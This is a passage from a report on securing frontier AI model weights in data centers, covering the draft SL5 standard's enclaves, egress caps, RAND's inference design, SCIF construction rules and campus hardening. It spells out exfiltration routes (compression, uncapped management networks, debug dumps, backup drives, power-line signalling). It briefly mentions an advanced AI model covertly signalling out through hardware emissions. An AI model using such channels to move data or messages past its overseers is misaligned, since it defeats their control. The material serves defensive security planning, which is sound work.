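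Confidential computing on an ordinary GPU depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would remove most of these components, including the operating system, drivers and general-purpose instructions, and keep only the fixed operations needed to run a model. The weights would go into memory that can be written only once. Prompts and answers would use separate memory, with no physical path for the weights to reach it. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. A chip this simple might also be easier to verify mathematically than a GPU with billions of transistors.

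The module would let a developer run a model in a less protected hall, or even in someone else's building. It would not stop attackers from imitating the model by collecting its answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting what each answer reveals, for instance by withholding the model's reasoning or adding a little noise, but there is no proven way to do this without making the model less useful.

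Model size is another difficulty. A trillion weights at 4 bits each need at least 0.5 TB, more than the memory of two GB200 GPUs. A frontier model would therefore need several accelerators inside one seal, or several sealed modules with encrypted links between them. Gekker and colleagues hope to keep the performance loss below 10 percent. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. The module could easily arrive too late for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

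It would do little for training in any case, because training changes the weights every few seconds and the module's memory can be written only once. A training version would need rewritable memory, space for gradients and optimizer state, and very fast encrypted links to thousands of other modules. It would also need more flexible software, because researchers often change how they train, and that flexibility would bring back some of the complexity the module is supposed to remove.

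A module might support limited kinds of training. It could keep the main weights fixed and train a small set of additional weights in its working memory. It could also generate samples for reinforcement learning if the developer loaded new weights after each update, but the accelerators that calculated the updates would still need their own protection.

For pre-training, then, no available or planned device can replace physical protection around the accelerators. Confidential computing is still worth using inside that perimeter, because it puts another barrier between the weights and an intruder who gets past the guards or a technician who works there.

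## Building an enclave that contains the accelerators

Since weights are readable wherever accelerators use them, the strongest protection has to surround the accelerators too. Two public designs, the draft SL5 standard and RAND's secure inference data center, do this and restrict what data can leave. The SL5 standard covers both the training and the use of a developer's most capable models, while RAND's design only runs trained models. An outgoing link capped at 100 kilobytes (kB) per second would take about 231 days to carry 2 TB of weights. A link fast enough for a large commercial service could carry them out in 14 hours, so a capped enclave suits internal research much better than a product with millions of users.

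### The SL5 Network and its Weight Enclaves

In Thiergart and colleagues' design, an air-gapped "SL5 Network", with no connection to the internet or any other outside network, holds everything a developer needs to build covered models. Within it, one or more Weight Enclaves contain every accelerator that loads a covered model, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability (research on the model's internal workings). The enclaves connect to the rest of the SL5 Network only through controlled interfaces, which let code and requests in and answers out.

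Every machine on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, even if it is outside the Weight Enclaves. Red Zones are hardened to rules based on those for secret intelligence. Moving experiments out of an enclave shrinks the area with the strictest rules, but it does not reduce the number of accelerators that need a hardened building. If one building at Abilene trained a covered model and two more ran its experiments, the enclave would hold 50,000 GPUs, but the developer would have to harden all three buildings, which hold 150,000. Only work with no network path to protected information can stay in ordinary halls, which the draft calls Black Zones.

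The air gap also rules out selling direct access to a covered model, because customers cannot reach it. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect a model that automates AI research to be worth more used inside the company than sold as a product. In 2025, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. The draft allows inference, but only for internal use.

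Thiergart also said that frontier engineers would not move to the desert to work beside a data center, which helps explain why the SL5 Network extends to city offices. Each connection between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. When traffic from a Weight Enclave leaves a Red Zone, it must also run through hardened conduit with alarms. The draft requires this conduit even for encrypted traffic, while government rules require it only for unencrypted traffic.

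### Code, people and approvals

Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature can run in a Weight Enclave. A researcher who wants to change the training program writes the new version on the wider SL5 Network, tries it on a small model there and submits it for testing. If it passes, an authorized person signs it, and the enclave's machines check the signature before running it. The results come back through the capped link, perhaps as a table of error rates instead of raw data.

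This procedure slows down anyone who needs to look at the model directly. If the error suddenly rises during a training run, an engineer has to write a diagnostic program and wait for approval instead of opening a command line to investigate. Interpretability research would probably suffer most, because researchers tend to choose each experiment based on the result of the last one. A developer could prepare signed diagnostic tools with adjustable settings, but the more flexible these tools are, the more an attacker can do with them.

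The rules are looser for experiments that a covered model designs. An automated researcher could write far more programs than people could review, so Thiergart and colleagues let these programs run without full human review on confined machines outside the enclave.

Sensitive operations need approval from two people. Developers decide which commands require this, but the draft emphasizes those that involve covered models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian, someone in the highest of five personnel levels. Software can enforce the rule by splitting a secret between the two approvers so that neither can act alone.

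Similar rules apply to entry. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorized people must always be present. A custodian must stay with visiting technicians throughout and log what they do. The developer rescreens custodians every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues rely on two-person rules partly because a private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The rules force a spy to recruit or deceive a second person, but deception may be easy if that person approves dozens of routine requests a day.

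### Rack, room or building

Inside a Weight Enclave, the racks that process covered models need their own shielding against stray radio emissions, as well as the shielding in the walls. The specification requires 100 decibels of shielding from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The shielding is meant to stop a spy's antenna from picking up secrets and to stop an advanced AI model from sending messages by deliberately varying its hardware's emissions. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need to meet the full specification. Shielding works poorly while a rack is open for repair, and every rack needs openings for power, cooling and network cables.

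They also leave open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. An inference enclave could be very small, since one GB200 rack can hold several copies of a trillion-weight model. A large training run fills hundreds or thousands of racks, so securing them individually would mean locking each one and protecting all the cables between them. If the enclave had its own room or building, technicians who service less sensitive machines would not need to walk past the racks that hold the weights.

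The choice has a limited effect on construction, because the racks will still stand in a Red Zone even if the final standard allows rack-level enclaves. A more detailed standard for the rooms may follow. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on "AI705", which adapts the government's building rules to AI data centers.

### How an egress cap works

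An egress cap limits how much an attacker can steal, whatever method they use. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB has left the data center, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB. Unlike most security software, a cap does not have to recognize an attack to stop it, as long as the cap covers every way out.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that someone who takes over the enclave's software cannot raise it. A developer could, for example, use networking equipment that is physically incapable of higher speeds. The time needed to steal a model is then at least its size divided by the speed of the link:

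2 TB ÷ 100 kB per second = 20 million seconds ≈ 231 days

Compression shortens this time to 58 days if a thief can shrink the weights to a quarter of their size without ruining the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies this problem and lists making weights harder to compress as a possible defense. A developer cannot know how well an attacker will compress a model, so it should set the cap with a wide margin.

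The draft gives no figure for the cap. An operator could set one by deciding how long the model must stay secret and working backward. To keep a model safe for a year from a thief who compresses it fourfold, the cap would have to be about 16 kB per second. The SL5 attacker can work for years, so the cap also depends on how quickly newer models make the old one less valuable.

| Outgoing limit | Time to send 2 TB | Time if compressed fourfold | Tokens per second at 4 bytes each |
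|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kB per second | 4 years | 1 year | 4,000 |
| 100 kB per second | 231 days | 58 days | 25,000 |
| 1.25 MB per second | 19 days | 5 days | 310,000 |
| 40 MB per second | 14 hours | 3.5 hours | 10 million |

These times assume that the thief uses the entire link, which would block the developer's own traffic and probably attract attention. A thief who used only a tenth of a 100 kB link would need about a year and a half to steal even the compressed model. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add monitoring for unusual traffic and for data hidden inside ordinary messages. Slow theft is harder during training than afterward, because the weights keep changing and pieces captured weeks apart may not work together.

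The limit must apply to the enclave as a whole. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works out an example limit of 125 kB per second for each group of 128 GPUs. A limit per group makes sense for helping countries check that a data center is not secretly training a large model, which is the paper's aim. But Abilene's 400,000 GPUs would form about 3,100 such groups, with a combined limit of roughly 390 MB per second. An attacker who controlled all of them could send out 2 TB in under an hour and a half.

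Scher and Thiergart thought operators could introduce such limits within two years, mainly by downgrading existing connections. They noted that loading Llama 3 405B into a group of GPUs at 125 kB per second would take about 75 days, so they proposed allowing occasional fast transfers, for instance once every 48 hours. An enclave built to prevent theft only needs to cap outgoing data, so weights and training data can arrive at full speed.

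A cap on outbound bandwidth does almost nothing to protect small secrets. At 100 kB per second, a 32-byte key can leave in less than a millisecond, and 8.6 GB, or several million pages of text, can leave in a day. The developer has to protect keys and training methods in other ways.

### Which uses fit under a cap

The cap works only if a model is much larger than the outputs the developer needs from it. Training meets this condition easily, because the developer needs only progress reports until the run ends. Evaluation produces mostly scores. Interpretability work can generate huge amounts of data about the model's internal state, but signed programs inside the enclave can analyze that data and send out summaries.

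The link can also support a limited amount of automated research. If an AI agent writes 50 tokens per second at 4 bytes each, a link carrying 100 kB per second can serve 500 agents writing nonstop. Much of what a modern model writes is reasoning that nobody outside the enclave needs, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it before the answer leaves. If this kept nine-tenths of the text inside, the same link could serve 5,000 agents.

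A bandwidth limit strict enough to protect the weights would be too low for a mass-market service. Ten million tokens per second at 4 bytes each would require 40 MB per second, and a thief who controlled that link could take 2 TB in 14 hours. A gigawatt campus could plausibly run such a service. At the speed Scher and Thiergart used for Llama 3 405B, 400,000 GPUs would generate about 25 million tokens per second.

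Compressing the answers helps considerably, because text compresses much better than weights. Scher and Thiergart thought text would probably compress to less than one bit per token. At one bit each, ten million tokens per second need only 1.25 MB per second, which raises the time needed to steal 2 TB to 19 days. A thief who compressed the weights fourfold would still need less than five days.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further, proposing that the most capable model only answer questions, using a strictly limited number of bits, while a less capable "gateway" model uses the answers to write the full text. Ten yes-or-no answers use ten bits, so a 100 kB/s link could handle 80,000 such exchanges per second. Customers would probably lose some of the stronger model's ability, since the weaker model would write everything they read.

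Pictures and video take up far more data than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output, so that the language model's servers need to send out only what the model itself produces.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits egress, so developers can adopt egress caps without building a full SL5 site. The paper also recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every outgoing message must match an incoming request. This would prevent malicious software inside the enclave from starting to send data on its own, but an accomplice outside could still send requests for it to answer.

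### Keys, checkpoints and backups

Working checkpoints belong inside the compute enclave. A full checkpoint of a trillion-weight model is about 14 TB and would take more than four years to cross a 100 kB/s link. The enclave must therefore include the fast storage that the training run uses and the servers that manage it. It can also contain a storage vault for finished weights and keys, with stricter access controls than the surrounding halls.

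The key broker, which decides which machines can read the weights, should also be inside the enclave. Running it on an ordinary company network or renting it from a cloud provider gives attackers a way to reach the weights without breaching the enclave.

Backups are harder. A developer needs a copy elsewhere in case a fire or an attack destroys the site, and the cap means that this copy has to leave on encrypted drives. A thief who gets hold of the drives then needs only the 32-byte key, and the cap does almost nothing to stop something that small from getting out. The safest arrangement is to store the drives in a second vault with comparable protection and to keep the keys in hardware that uses them without revealing them.

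The second site also needs a way to recover the keys, or the backup will be useless if the first site is lost. The developer could split a recovery key among several custodians so that, for example, any three of five could restore it together. Writing, moving or decrypting a drive should require two-person approval, because physical media are the only route designed to carry a whole model past the cap.

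### One facility per enclave

Each Weight Enclave must stay within one facility. The draft provides for protected connections between buildings, so several buildings on one campus could probably form a single enclave. A developer can have more enclaves at other sites, but it may not connect them directly over a network, and it must use encrypted drives for any transfer that exceeds the cap.

This rule conflicts with training a single model at several sites, which some developers want to do to combine computing from different places. Prime Intellect, for example, aims to train models across continents. In ordinary data-parallel training, sites must exchange gradients after every step, and a full set of gradients is about as large as the weights. For Llama 3 405B, Scher and Thiergart put the traffic at 131 GB per second in each direction. With a trillion weights and a cap of 100 kB per second,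 a single exchange of 16-bit gradients would take 231 days, as long as it would take to steal the model.

Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. According to Scher and Thiergart, a model with 150 million weights performed about as well as with standard training when its copies trained for 500 steps between exchanges. With 125 steps between exchanges, a model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than with standard training. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning without harming the result.

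Scher and Thiergart estimated that combining the two ideas could reduce communication 10,000-fold. This is a rough guess, as they acknowledge, because it multiplies results from different experiments on models far smaller than Llama 3 405B. Even if it is right, training Llama 3 405B would need 13.1 MB per second, and a thief who controlled that link could take the whole model in about 17 hours. More efficient methods may lower the required bandwidth, but a link fast enough for training will tend to allow theft as long as the sites exchange updates to all the weights.

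Drives could replace the link if the sites exchanged updates only once a day. At Llama 3's pace of one step every six seconds, each site would take about 14,000 steps between exchanges, 28 times as many as in the DiLoCo experiment. The sites' copies of the model might drift too far apart to combine well. Daily deliveries would also give thieves hundreds of chances a year to intercept a drive, so the developer would depend heavily on its encryption and couriers.

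Giving each site a different job is more practical. One enclave could train the model and send the finished weights on a drive to inference enclaves elsewhere, which would need only one delivery per version. Reinforcement learning is harder to split between sites because the machines that generate samples need frequent weight updates.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link against a state. If the devices can, a later version of the standard might relax the rule for training. For now, a developer that plans to meet the draft standard should assume that its largest training run must fit on one site.

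### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's design only has to run trained models. It divides the system into strictly separated partitions connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction.

A typical data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a light sensor at the other. Since the receiving side has no light source, it cannot send anything back, even if an attacker controls all its software. An inference site needs at least one path for requests and another for answers. Diodes can keep the two separate and prevent an attacker from using the incoming path to extract weights. The outgoing path still carries data out of the site, so the site must control what data it sends and how fast.

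RAND uses formally verified protocols for traffic between partitions. In formal verification, engineers describe precisely what a system may do, then prove mathematically that the design never does anything else. The proof covers every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. But the proof can't catch errors in the description or cover anything it leaves out, such as radio emissions. Proofs are much easier for small systems, which is one reason RAND leaves out every feature the site does not need.

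Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a consultant, had presented similar choices about four months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They started from the losses a site must prevent, drew a generic design, removed unnecessary steps and features, and defined rules for what remained. They chose custom equipment, fixed software and no networking, with few people on site and restrictions on all incoming material. Users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions.

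Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems has limited benefits. This is close to a criticism of the SL5 draft, which adds strict controls to large clusters of general-purpose accelerators. Thiergart also wants developers to radically reduce complexity, but the SL5 enclave must support research that changes from week to week. RAND can remove much more complexity because its facility does only one job.

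Training would undo many of these simplifications. Developers often change their training code and bring in trillions of tokens of data, so the enclave could not rely on fixed software or few inputs. Technicians have to repair faults quickly because one failure can halt the whole run. More fundamentally, an inference site only needs a way for weights to enter, but a training site needs a way for them to leave unless the developer will only ever use the model there.

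| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability | Inference with trained models |
| Software in the enclave | Any code that passes testing and has a valid signature | Fixed |
| Connections | Air-gapped network; capped output from each enclave | Limited connections through one-way diodes and formally verified protocols |
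| Physical access | At least two authorized people; escorts for others | Restricted |
| Main limitation | Slow research; no direct customers; training at one site | Suited mainly to specialized uses |

A developer could combine the two designs by training a model in an SL5 enclave and sending the finished weights on a drive to a simpler RAND-style site for government users. Inference would keep the benefits of the simpler site, but the developer would still need an enclave large enough for training.

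### Signs that an enclave is failing

The most serious warning sign is a growing list of exceptions to the egress cap. Engineers will ask for a faster link to move a backup, replace a storage system or meet a deadline. A single 800-gigabit connection can carry 2 TB in 20 seconds, so even a brief exception can defeat the cap. Operators can also overlook the separate management network that many data centers use to restart and update servers. If that network leaves the enclave without a cap, weights can leave through it despite the limit on the main link. Nevo lists incorrect configuration and less secure login methods among the ways to bypass a security system.

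Copies made for debugging are another sign. Engineers often save the contents of memory when a program crashes. A full copy from one GB200 GPU would be 186 GB and could include a large part of the model. Sending it through a 100 kB/s link would take three weeks, which gives engineers a reason to carry it out on a drive instead. The developer can avoid this by analyzing crashes inside the enclave with signed tools and automatically deleting the copies.

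Keys held outside the enclave are harder to notice because nothing goes wrong until someone steals them. An administrator might keep a recovery key in an office safe, or a cloud service might still hold one from before the developer built the enclave. The developer should be able to list every key that can unlock a covered model, along with where it is and who can use it.

If an enclave shares power and cooling with ordinary halls, someone who controls a shared pump can shut down the enclave without entering it. Power lines can also leak information, because a machine's electricity use varies with what it computes, and malicious software could vary it deliberately to send a signal. At a hypothetical 100 bits per second, sending 2 TB this way would take about 5,000 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take less than three seconds.

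The draft standard requires special equipment to smooth the power supply of Red Zones, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open how isolated each Red Zone's power, cooling and fire suppression must be from those of other Red Zones. A developer needs to decide this early. IAPS warns that adding security after construction is harder and more expensive than designing it in, and separating shared pipes and power lines in a running data center would probably mean shutting down some of its accelerators.

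## Hardening the whole campus

Whole-campus hardening would give every accelerator hall the construction, guards and staffing of a Red Zone. The walls are a fairly small part of the job. Shielding grows with floor area, openings for pipes and cables grow with power, and vetting grows with the number of people who repair the machines. No publicly documented site applies such measures to a gigawatt of computing. The Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, which faced a similar choice, planned to shrink its high-security area instead.

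### Rules for rooms that hold secrets

The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), which can be single rooms or whole buildings. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs them, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the details, down to the spacing of screws.

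Thiergart and colleagues' adaptation replaces classified information with covered models and secrets, and government clearances with the developer's own vetting levels. It also makes the developer's chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority. Under the government rules, a separate accrediting official reviews the plans before construction and decides whether the finished facility passes. A developer that accredits itself would have to delay its own opening whenever a hall failed. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest in security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach, and self-accreditation does not correct that incentive.

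The rules are also changing. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes that year's update, which deals with radio and electromagnetic threats, as the largest in 15 years. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) reports that a January 2025 memorandum told all US SCIFs to comply with ICD 705 by the end of 2028. But according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a memorandum of May 4, 2026 withdrew the compliance plans contractors had been using to meet that deadline. The real estate firm adds that version 1.5.1 of the specifications still applies, that a revision is coming, and that existing facilities may have to meet it. A developer pouring foundations now should therefore leave room for heavier shielding than the current specifications require.

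### Walls, roofs and floors

A Red Zone needs a continuous barrier on all six sides, with no windows except where safety codes require them. The standard SCIF wall is only three layers of gypsum wallboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation between them and sealant at the top and bottom. Where nothing else protects the site, the builder adds steel mesh or plywood. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center counts these stronger walls as providing five minutes of protection against forced entry. Vaults, unlike ordinary SCIFs, require eight inches of reinforced concrete.

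Existing brick or concrete walls can also qualify, so many data halls may need little new wall. Roofs and floors are harder because they must resist entry to the same standard as the walls and cover much more area. If one of Abilene's half-million-square-foot buildings were a square, single-story box 30 feet high, it would have about 85,000 square feet of wall and a million square feet of roof and floor, so walls would make up only 8 percent of the enclosure. Across eight such buildings, the developer would have to secure about 8 million square feet of roof and floor.

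Floors are especially disruptive to shield after construction. A builder can put metal shielding under a slab or raised floor before the racks arrive, but adding it later means moving the racks, pipes and cables above.

Soundproofing probably needs less effort. The rules exist mainly to stop people from overhearing secret conversations, and the government specifications waive the acoustic requirements for doors to areas where nobody discusses secrets. Thiergart and colleagues keep acoustic protection for Red Zones in general. A later version of their standard could reasonably relax it for halls where technicians replace parts without discussing the model.

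### Openings for cooling and power

A data hall turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which has to cross the barrier, but the specifications call for as few openings as possible. A vent or duct larger than 96 square inches (about 10 by 10 inches) needs steel bars or a grille unless one side is under six inches, and inspectors need a hatch to check it.

Liquid cooling helps a great deal here. If water absorbs the 103 megawatts of heat from one Abilene building's computing equipment and warms by 10 degrees Celsius, the flow is:

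103,000,000 watts ÷ (4,186 joules per kg per degree × 10 degrees) ≈ 2,460 kg per second

At 3 meters per second, the water needs pipes with a total cross-section of about 9 square feet in each direction. Outside air moving at the same speed and warming by the same amount would need about 30,000 square feet of openings each way. Liquid-cooled racks still release some heat into the room, but cold-water coils inside the hall can remove it without large vents.

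If one pipe provided all nine square feet, it would be 40 inches across, wide enough for a person to crawl through when empty. Several smaller pipes would prevent this, but each one adds a hole to seal and inspect. Metal pipes can also carry electrical signals through a shielded wall, so the specifications may require grounding or a nonconducting section. IAPS also lists cables, cooling and power systems among the parts that attackers may tamper with before installation.

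Secrecy and reliability conflict over how power lines should enter a building. The specifications recommend that electrical lines enter a SCIF at a single point, because that makes them easier to filter and inspect. Data centers often bring in redundant power lines by separate routes, so that one accident can't cut off the whole building. A single entry point would also let a saboteur cut off the power by attacking one place. A developer worried about sabotage should probably accept a second entry point and filter the lines at both.

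The supply voltage also affects how much cable must pass through the barrier. At 34,500 volts, 103 megawatts requires about 1,700 amps, which a few sets of cables can carry. At 480 volts, it would require about 124,000 amps and far more cable. Placing the transformers inside the barrier keeps the number of openings down, but brings high-voltage equipment and the people who service it into the Red Zone.

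### Shielding and distance

IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its electromagnetic or power emissions. Independent researchers find this hard to check because chip makers keep their designs secret. Thiergart and colleagues address this risk with shielding throughout the Red Zone, filtered power and a ban on wireless devices, in addition to the shielded racks they require for covered models.

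Shielding a building means lining it with metal and treating every seam, door, cable and duct, because radio waves can leak through small gaps. The draft's rack specification goes up to 10 gigahertz, and blocking that frequency requires metal vents with channels narrower than about 1.5 centimeters. The initial work grows mainly with the size of the building. Doors need conductive seals that wear out with use, so upkeep depends on how often people pass through them.

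Government practice is somewhat more flexible than the draft. A certified TEMPEST technical authority, a specialist in what the government calls TEMPEST (protection against such emissions), decides whether a SCIF needs shielding. The decision depends on how weak the signals are at the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the surrounding area that the operator can search and control. A large campus can benefit from this rule because a signal's power in open air falls with the square of distance. An antenna 1,000 feet from a rack receives about one ten-thousandth of the power available at 10 feet, a reduction of 40 decibels.

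Relying on distance to weaken signals costs less than metal shielding, but it provides less than the 100 decibels of reduction that the draft requires for racks, and it works only while spies stay outside the fence. A receiver in a contractor's van or toolbox could be a few feet from the building. At Abilene, construction for Microsoft next door limits how much of the surrounding land the operator controls. A private developer also lacks the classified threat information that government specialists use to decide how much shielding is enough.

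### Alarms and guards

Red Zones need sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside. Thiergart and colleagues require guards to respond within 5 minutes where secrets are in open storage, and within 15 minutes where staff lock them in approved safes whenever the space is empty. A running data hall is open storage because staff cannot lock working racks in a safe.

The government's rules raise the limit for open storage in the United States to 15 minutes if a site has "security in depth", meaning outer layers that make guards more likely to detect intruders before they reach the SCIF. A fenced compound with controlled gates can qualify if the accrediting official agrees. *ICS 705-1*, the standard that the technical specifications implement, also permits less stringent construction in such cases, so a campus fence can make each hall cheaper to protect.

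A five-minute response is difficult on a large site. If Abilene's 1,000 acres formed a square, each side would be 1.25 miles long. A patrol car driving from the center to a corner on a grid of roads at 20 miles per hour would take nearly four minutes. The guards would then have to get through the entrance and might have to cross a hall 700 feet wide. The buildings do not reach the corners, so the drive would be shorter, but guards at one central post would still have little time. Two or three posts, or guards inside each building, would be more realistic.

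Even a prompt response may come too late to stop a theft. A technician with legitimate access can attach a device to a server without triggering any sensor. Motion detectors are of limited use in a hall that people occupy day and night, because staff have to disarm them wherever they are working. Detection there depends mostly on colleagues noticing something odd.

### Cables and doors

A Red Zone needs walls and a roof, so a fence around open ground does not create one. Each building would form its own zone, and protected traffic from a Weight Enclave would pass between buildings in hardened, alarmed conduit. Connecting every pair of eight buildings directly would take 28 routes, while connecting them through a central hub in one building would take seven. A training run across the whole campus needs very fast connections between buildings, so each route could contain a large bundle of fibers.

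Thiergart and colleagues require a vestibule with interlocking doors at every entry and exit. The second door stays shut until the system has checked the person inside and confirmed that nobody followed them in. The government specifications allow only one main door per SCIF, plus the secondary doors and emergency exits that building codes require. A building 700 feet across needs many emergency exits, each with an alarm that is always on.

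Each building also needs an entrance for equipment. One Abilene building holds roughly 700 racks, and the operator will replace them all when it buys new chips. The specifications permit steel roll-up doors that bolt from the inside, but a rack is too big for an ordinary vestibule. A guarded loading bay with doors at both ends could serve as a vestibule if staff had time to inspect each delivery.

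Broken equipment leaves by the same route. Government rules require staff to erase a discarded machine's volatile memory and remove its permanent storage for destruction. Operators often return failed parts to the supplier for repair or credit, so they would need a secure workshop in each hall and new terms with their suppliers. Diagnostic computers would have to stay inside the Red Zone, because a technician's laptop could leave with a copy of any data it had read.

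### Daily repairs

A campus with 400,000 GPUs would have about 100 GPU faults a day. Even custodians, the most thoroughly vetted staff, may not work alone in a Red Zone. If each repair occupied two custodians for two hours, 100 repairs a day would take 400 custodian-hours. Seven-day coverage would require 70 full-time custodians, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Keeping a pair in each of eight buildings around the clock would require another 67, although some of them could help with repairs.

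If vendor technicians did the repairs, they would add to this number. The government lets a security officer decide how many uncleared visitors one escort can watch, and uses lights or signs to warn staff that visitors are present. A strict ratio would suit data halls better, because one escort cannot see what several technicians are doing behind different racks.

The whole campus would employ more people than this. Amazon expects a new campus in Missouri to create more than 400 full-time jobs (Ray, 2026, *Amazon Announces Multibillion-Dollar Data Center in Missouri*). Ray does not give the site's power, so the comparison with Abilene is rough. Not everyone would need access to the halls, but electricians and cooling technicians often would.

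Finding enough custodians could be harder than building the walls. Candidates would complete a disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances, and interviewers would question them and people who know them. They would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the job. Highly paid researchers might tolerate the screening and restrictions for the chance to work on a frontier model, but a data center technician could take a similar job nearby without them.

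### Construction beside a running hall

Developers open large campuses one building at a time. At Abilene, two buildings were already in use in March 2026 while crews worked on the others. At that time, the campus fence enclosed both the accelerators and the construction site.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants US companies to build SCIFs, preferably employing US citizens. Permanent residents and some others with protected legal status may also work on them, but the accrediting official must ensure extra precautions for every worker who is not a citizen. Before the contract is awarded, the site security manager writes a construction security plan, which can include identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches. During renovations, barriers separate workers from the rooms in use.

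These rules are practical for an office renovation but much harder to apply to thousands of electricians, welders and pipefitters on a tight schedule. Limiting the work by citizenship would shrink the pool of workers, and searching every truck would slow deliveries. Someone who hides a listening device in a wall during construction can leave long before the first model arrives, so security has to begin when the foundations are laid. Cushman & Wakefield says that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer. The first Abilene building took about 16 months, so accreditation need not add much time if the developer plans for it from the start.

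Each completed hall needs its own guarded boundary until the last construction crew leaves, because the campus-wide perimeter does not exist during the years when the first halls may already hold a covered model. The developer faces the same problem again if it later expands the site.

The requirements grow in different ways:

| Requirement | Grows mainly with | Rough size for a campus like Abilene |
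|---|---|---|
| Fence, cameras and patrols | Length of the outer boundary | 5 miles around a square of 1,000 acres |
| Walls | Perimeter of each building | 0.7 million square feet |
| Roofs, floors, shielding and motion sensors | Floor area | 8 million square feet of roof and floor |
| Pipe openings and power filters | Power | 9 square feet of water pipe each way per building |
| Protected cable routes | Number of buildings | 7 to 28 routes |
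| Vestibules, vetting and escorts | People | About 70 custodians for repairs and up to 67 more on standing watch |

A fence costs less per acre as the site grows, because doubling the area of a square lengthens its boundary by only 41 percent. The cost per acre of shielding and staff does not fall in this way.

### Government data centers

The best-known large intelligence data center is the National Security Agency's in Bluffdale, Utah, on the grounds of Camp Williams, a National Guard training site. The Army Corps of Engineers managed its construction, and it cost between $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion. It has roughly a million square feet of buildings, with computers in about 100,000 square feet. The whole complex has a power capacity of about 65 megawatts and uses less power than the computing equipment in one Abilene building. It shows that a government can protect an entire data center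 of moderate size, but the agency does not publish how it built the halls or how many people can enter them.

Amazon has proposed a project much closer in scale. In 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. The new capacity is for its Top Secret and Secret regions and for GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. Amazon did not say how the total would be divided among the three, so the classified share could be much less than a gigawatt. MeriTalk noted that the company gave no locations or detailed schedule.

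The plan was still current in the summer of 2026, although it is unclear from Amazon's later announcements how much construction has started. Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026) reports that in June the company cited the $50 billion expansion while launching a cloud service for contractors that handle Secret information. These contractors previously had to build and maintain separate computer systems in their own facilities, but they can now use a physically isolated part of the infrastructure that serves the Defense Department. Northrop Grumman is the first customer. Amazon is betting that a few large protected sites will be cheaper and more capable than many small ones for this kind of work.

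In August, AWS and NVIDIA (2026) announced plans for government "AI factories", including 100,000 GPUs on secure infrastructure for federal and national security work. ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* adds that the facilities are meant for agencies at Impact Level 6 (the Defense Department's category for classified information up to Secret) and above. At the power per GPU planned for Abilene, 100,000 GPUs would use about 200 megawatts, three times the capacity of the Utah center, and newer chips would probably use more.

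Amazon has run an air-gapped cloud for Top Secret work since 2014, so a commercial company can operate accredited halls. But in its announcements, Amazon does not describe walls, shielding, guards or staffing, or indicate whether government customers will train frontier models there or mostly run finished ones. The difference matters because training requires many more connected accelerators.

Federal land is another possible starting point. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. These sites already have guards and restricted areas because of their nuclear work, but a data hall built on one would not automatically be inside a restricted area. The Oak Ridge Reservation covers more than 30,000 acres, while the high-security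 area at Y-12, its uranium plant, was about 150 acres. The department's announcement covered land, energy and private partners, and set no protection standard for the halls.

### The opposite choice at Y-12

Y-12 processes and stores highly enriched uranium for the US nuclear weapons program. For decades the uranium was in several aging buildings, so guards had to protect a large area. In 2010 the plant opened the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, a fortified storehouse for most of this material. The original plan was to build a new processing plant nearby and shrink the high-security area from 150 acres to about 15. The government later scaled back the processing plant and kept some older buildings in use, so more of the site stayed in the high-security area than planned.

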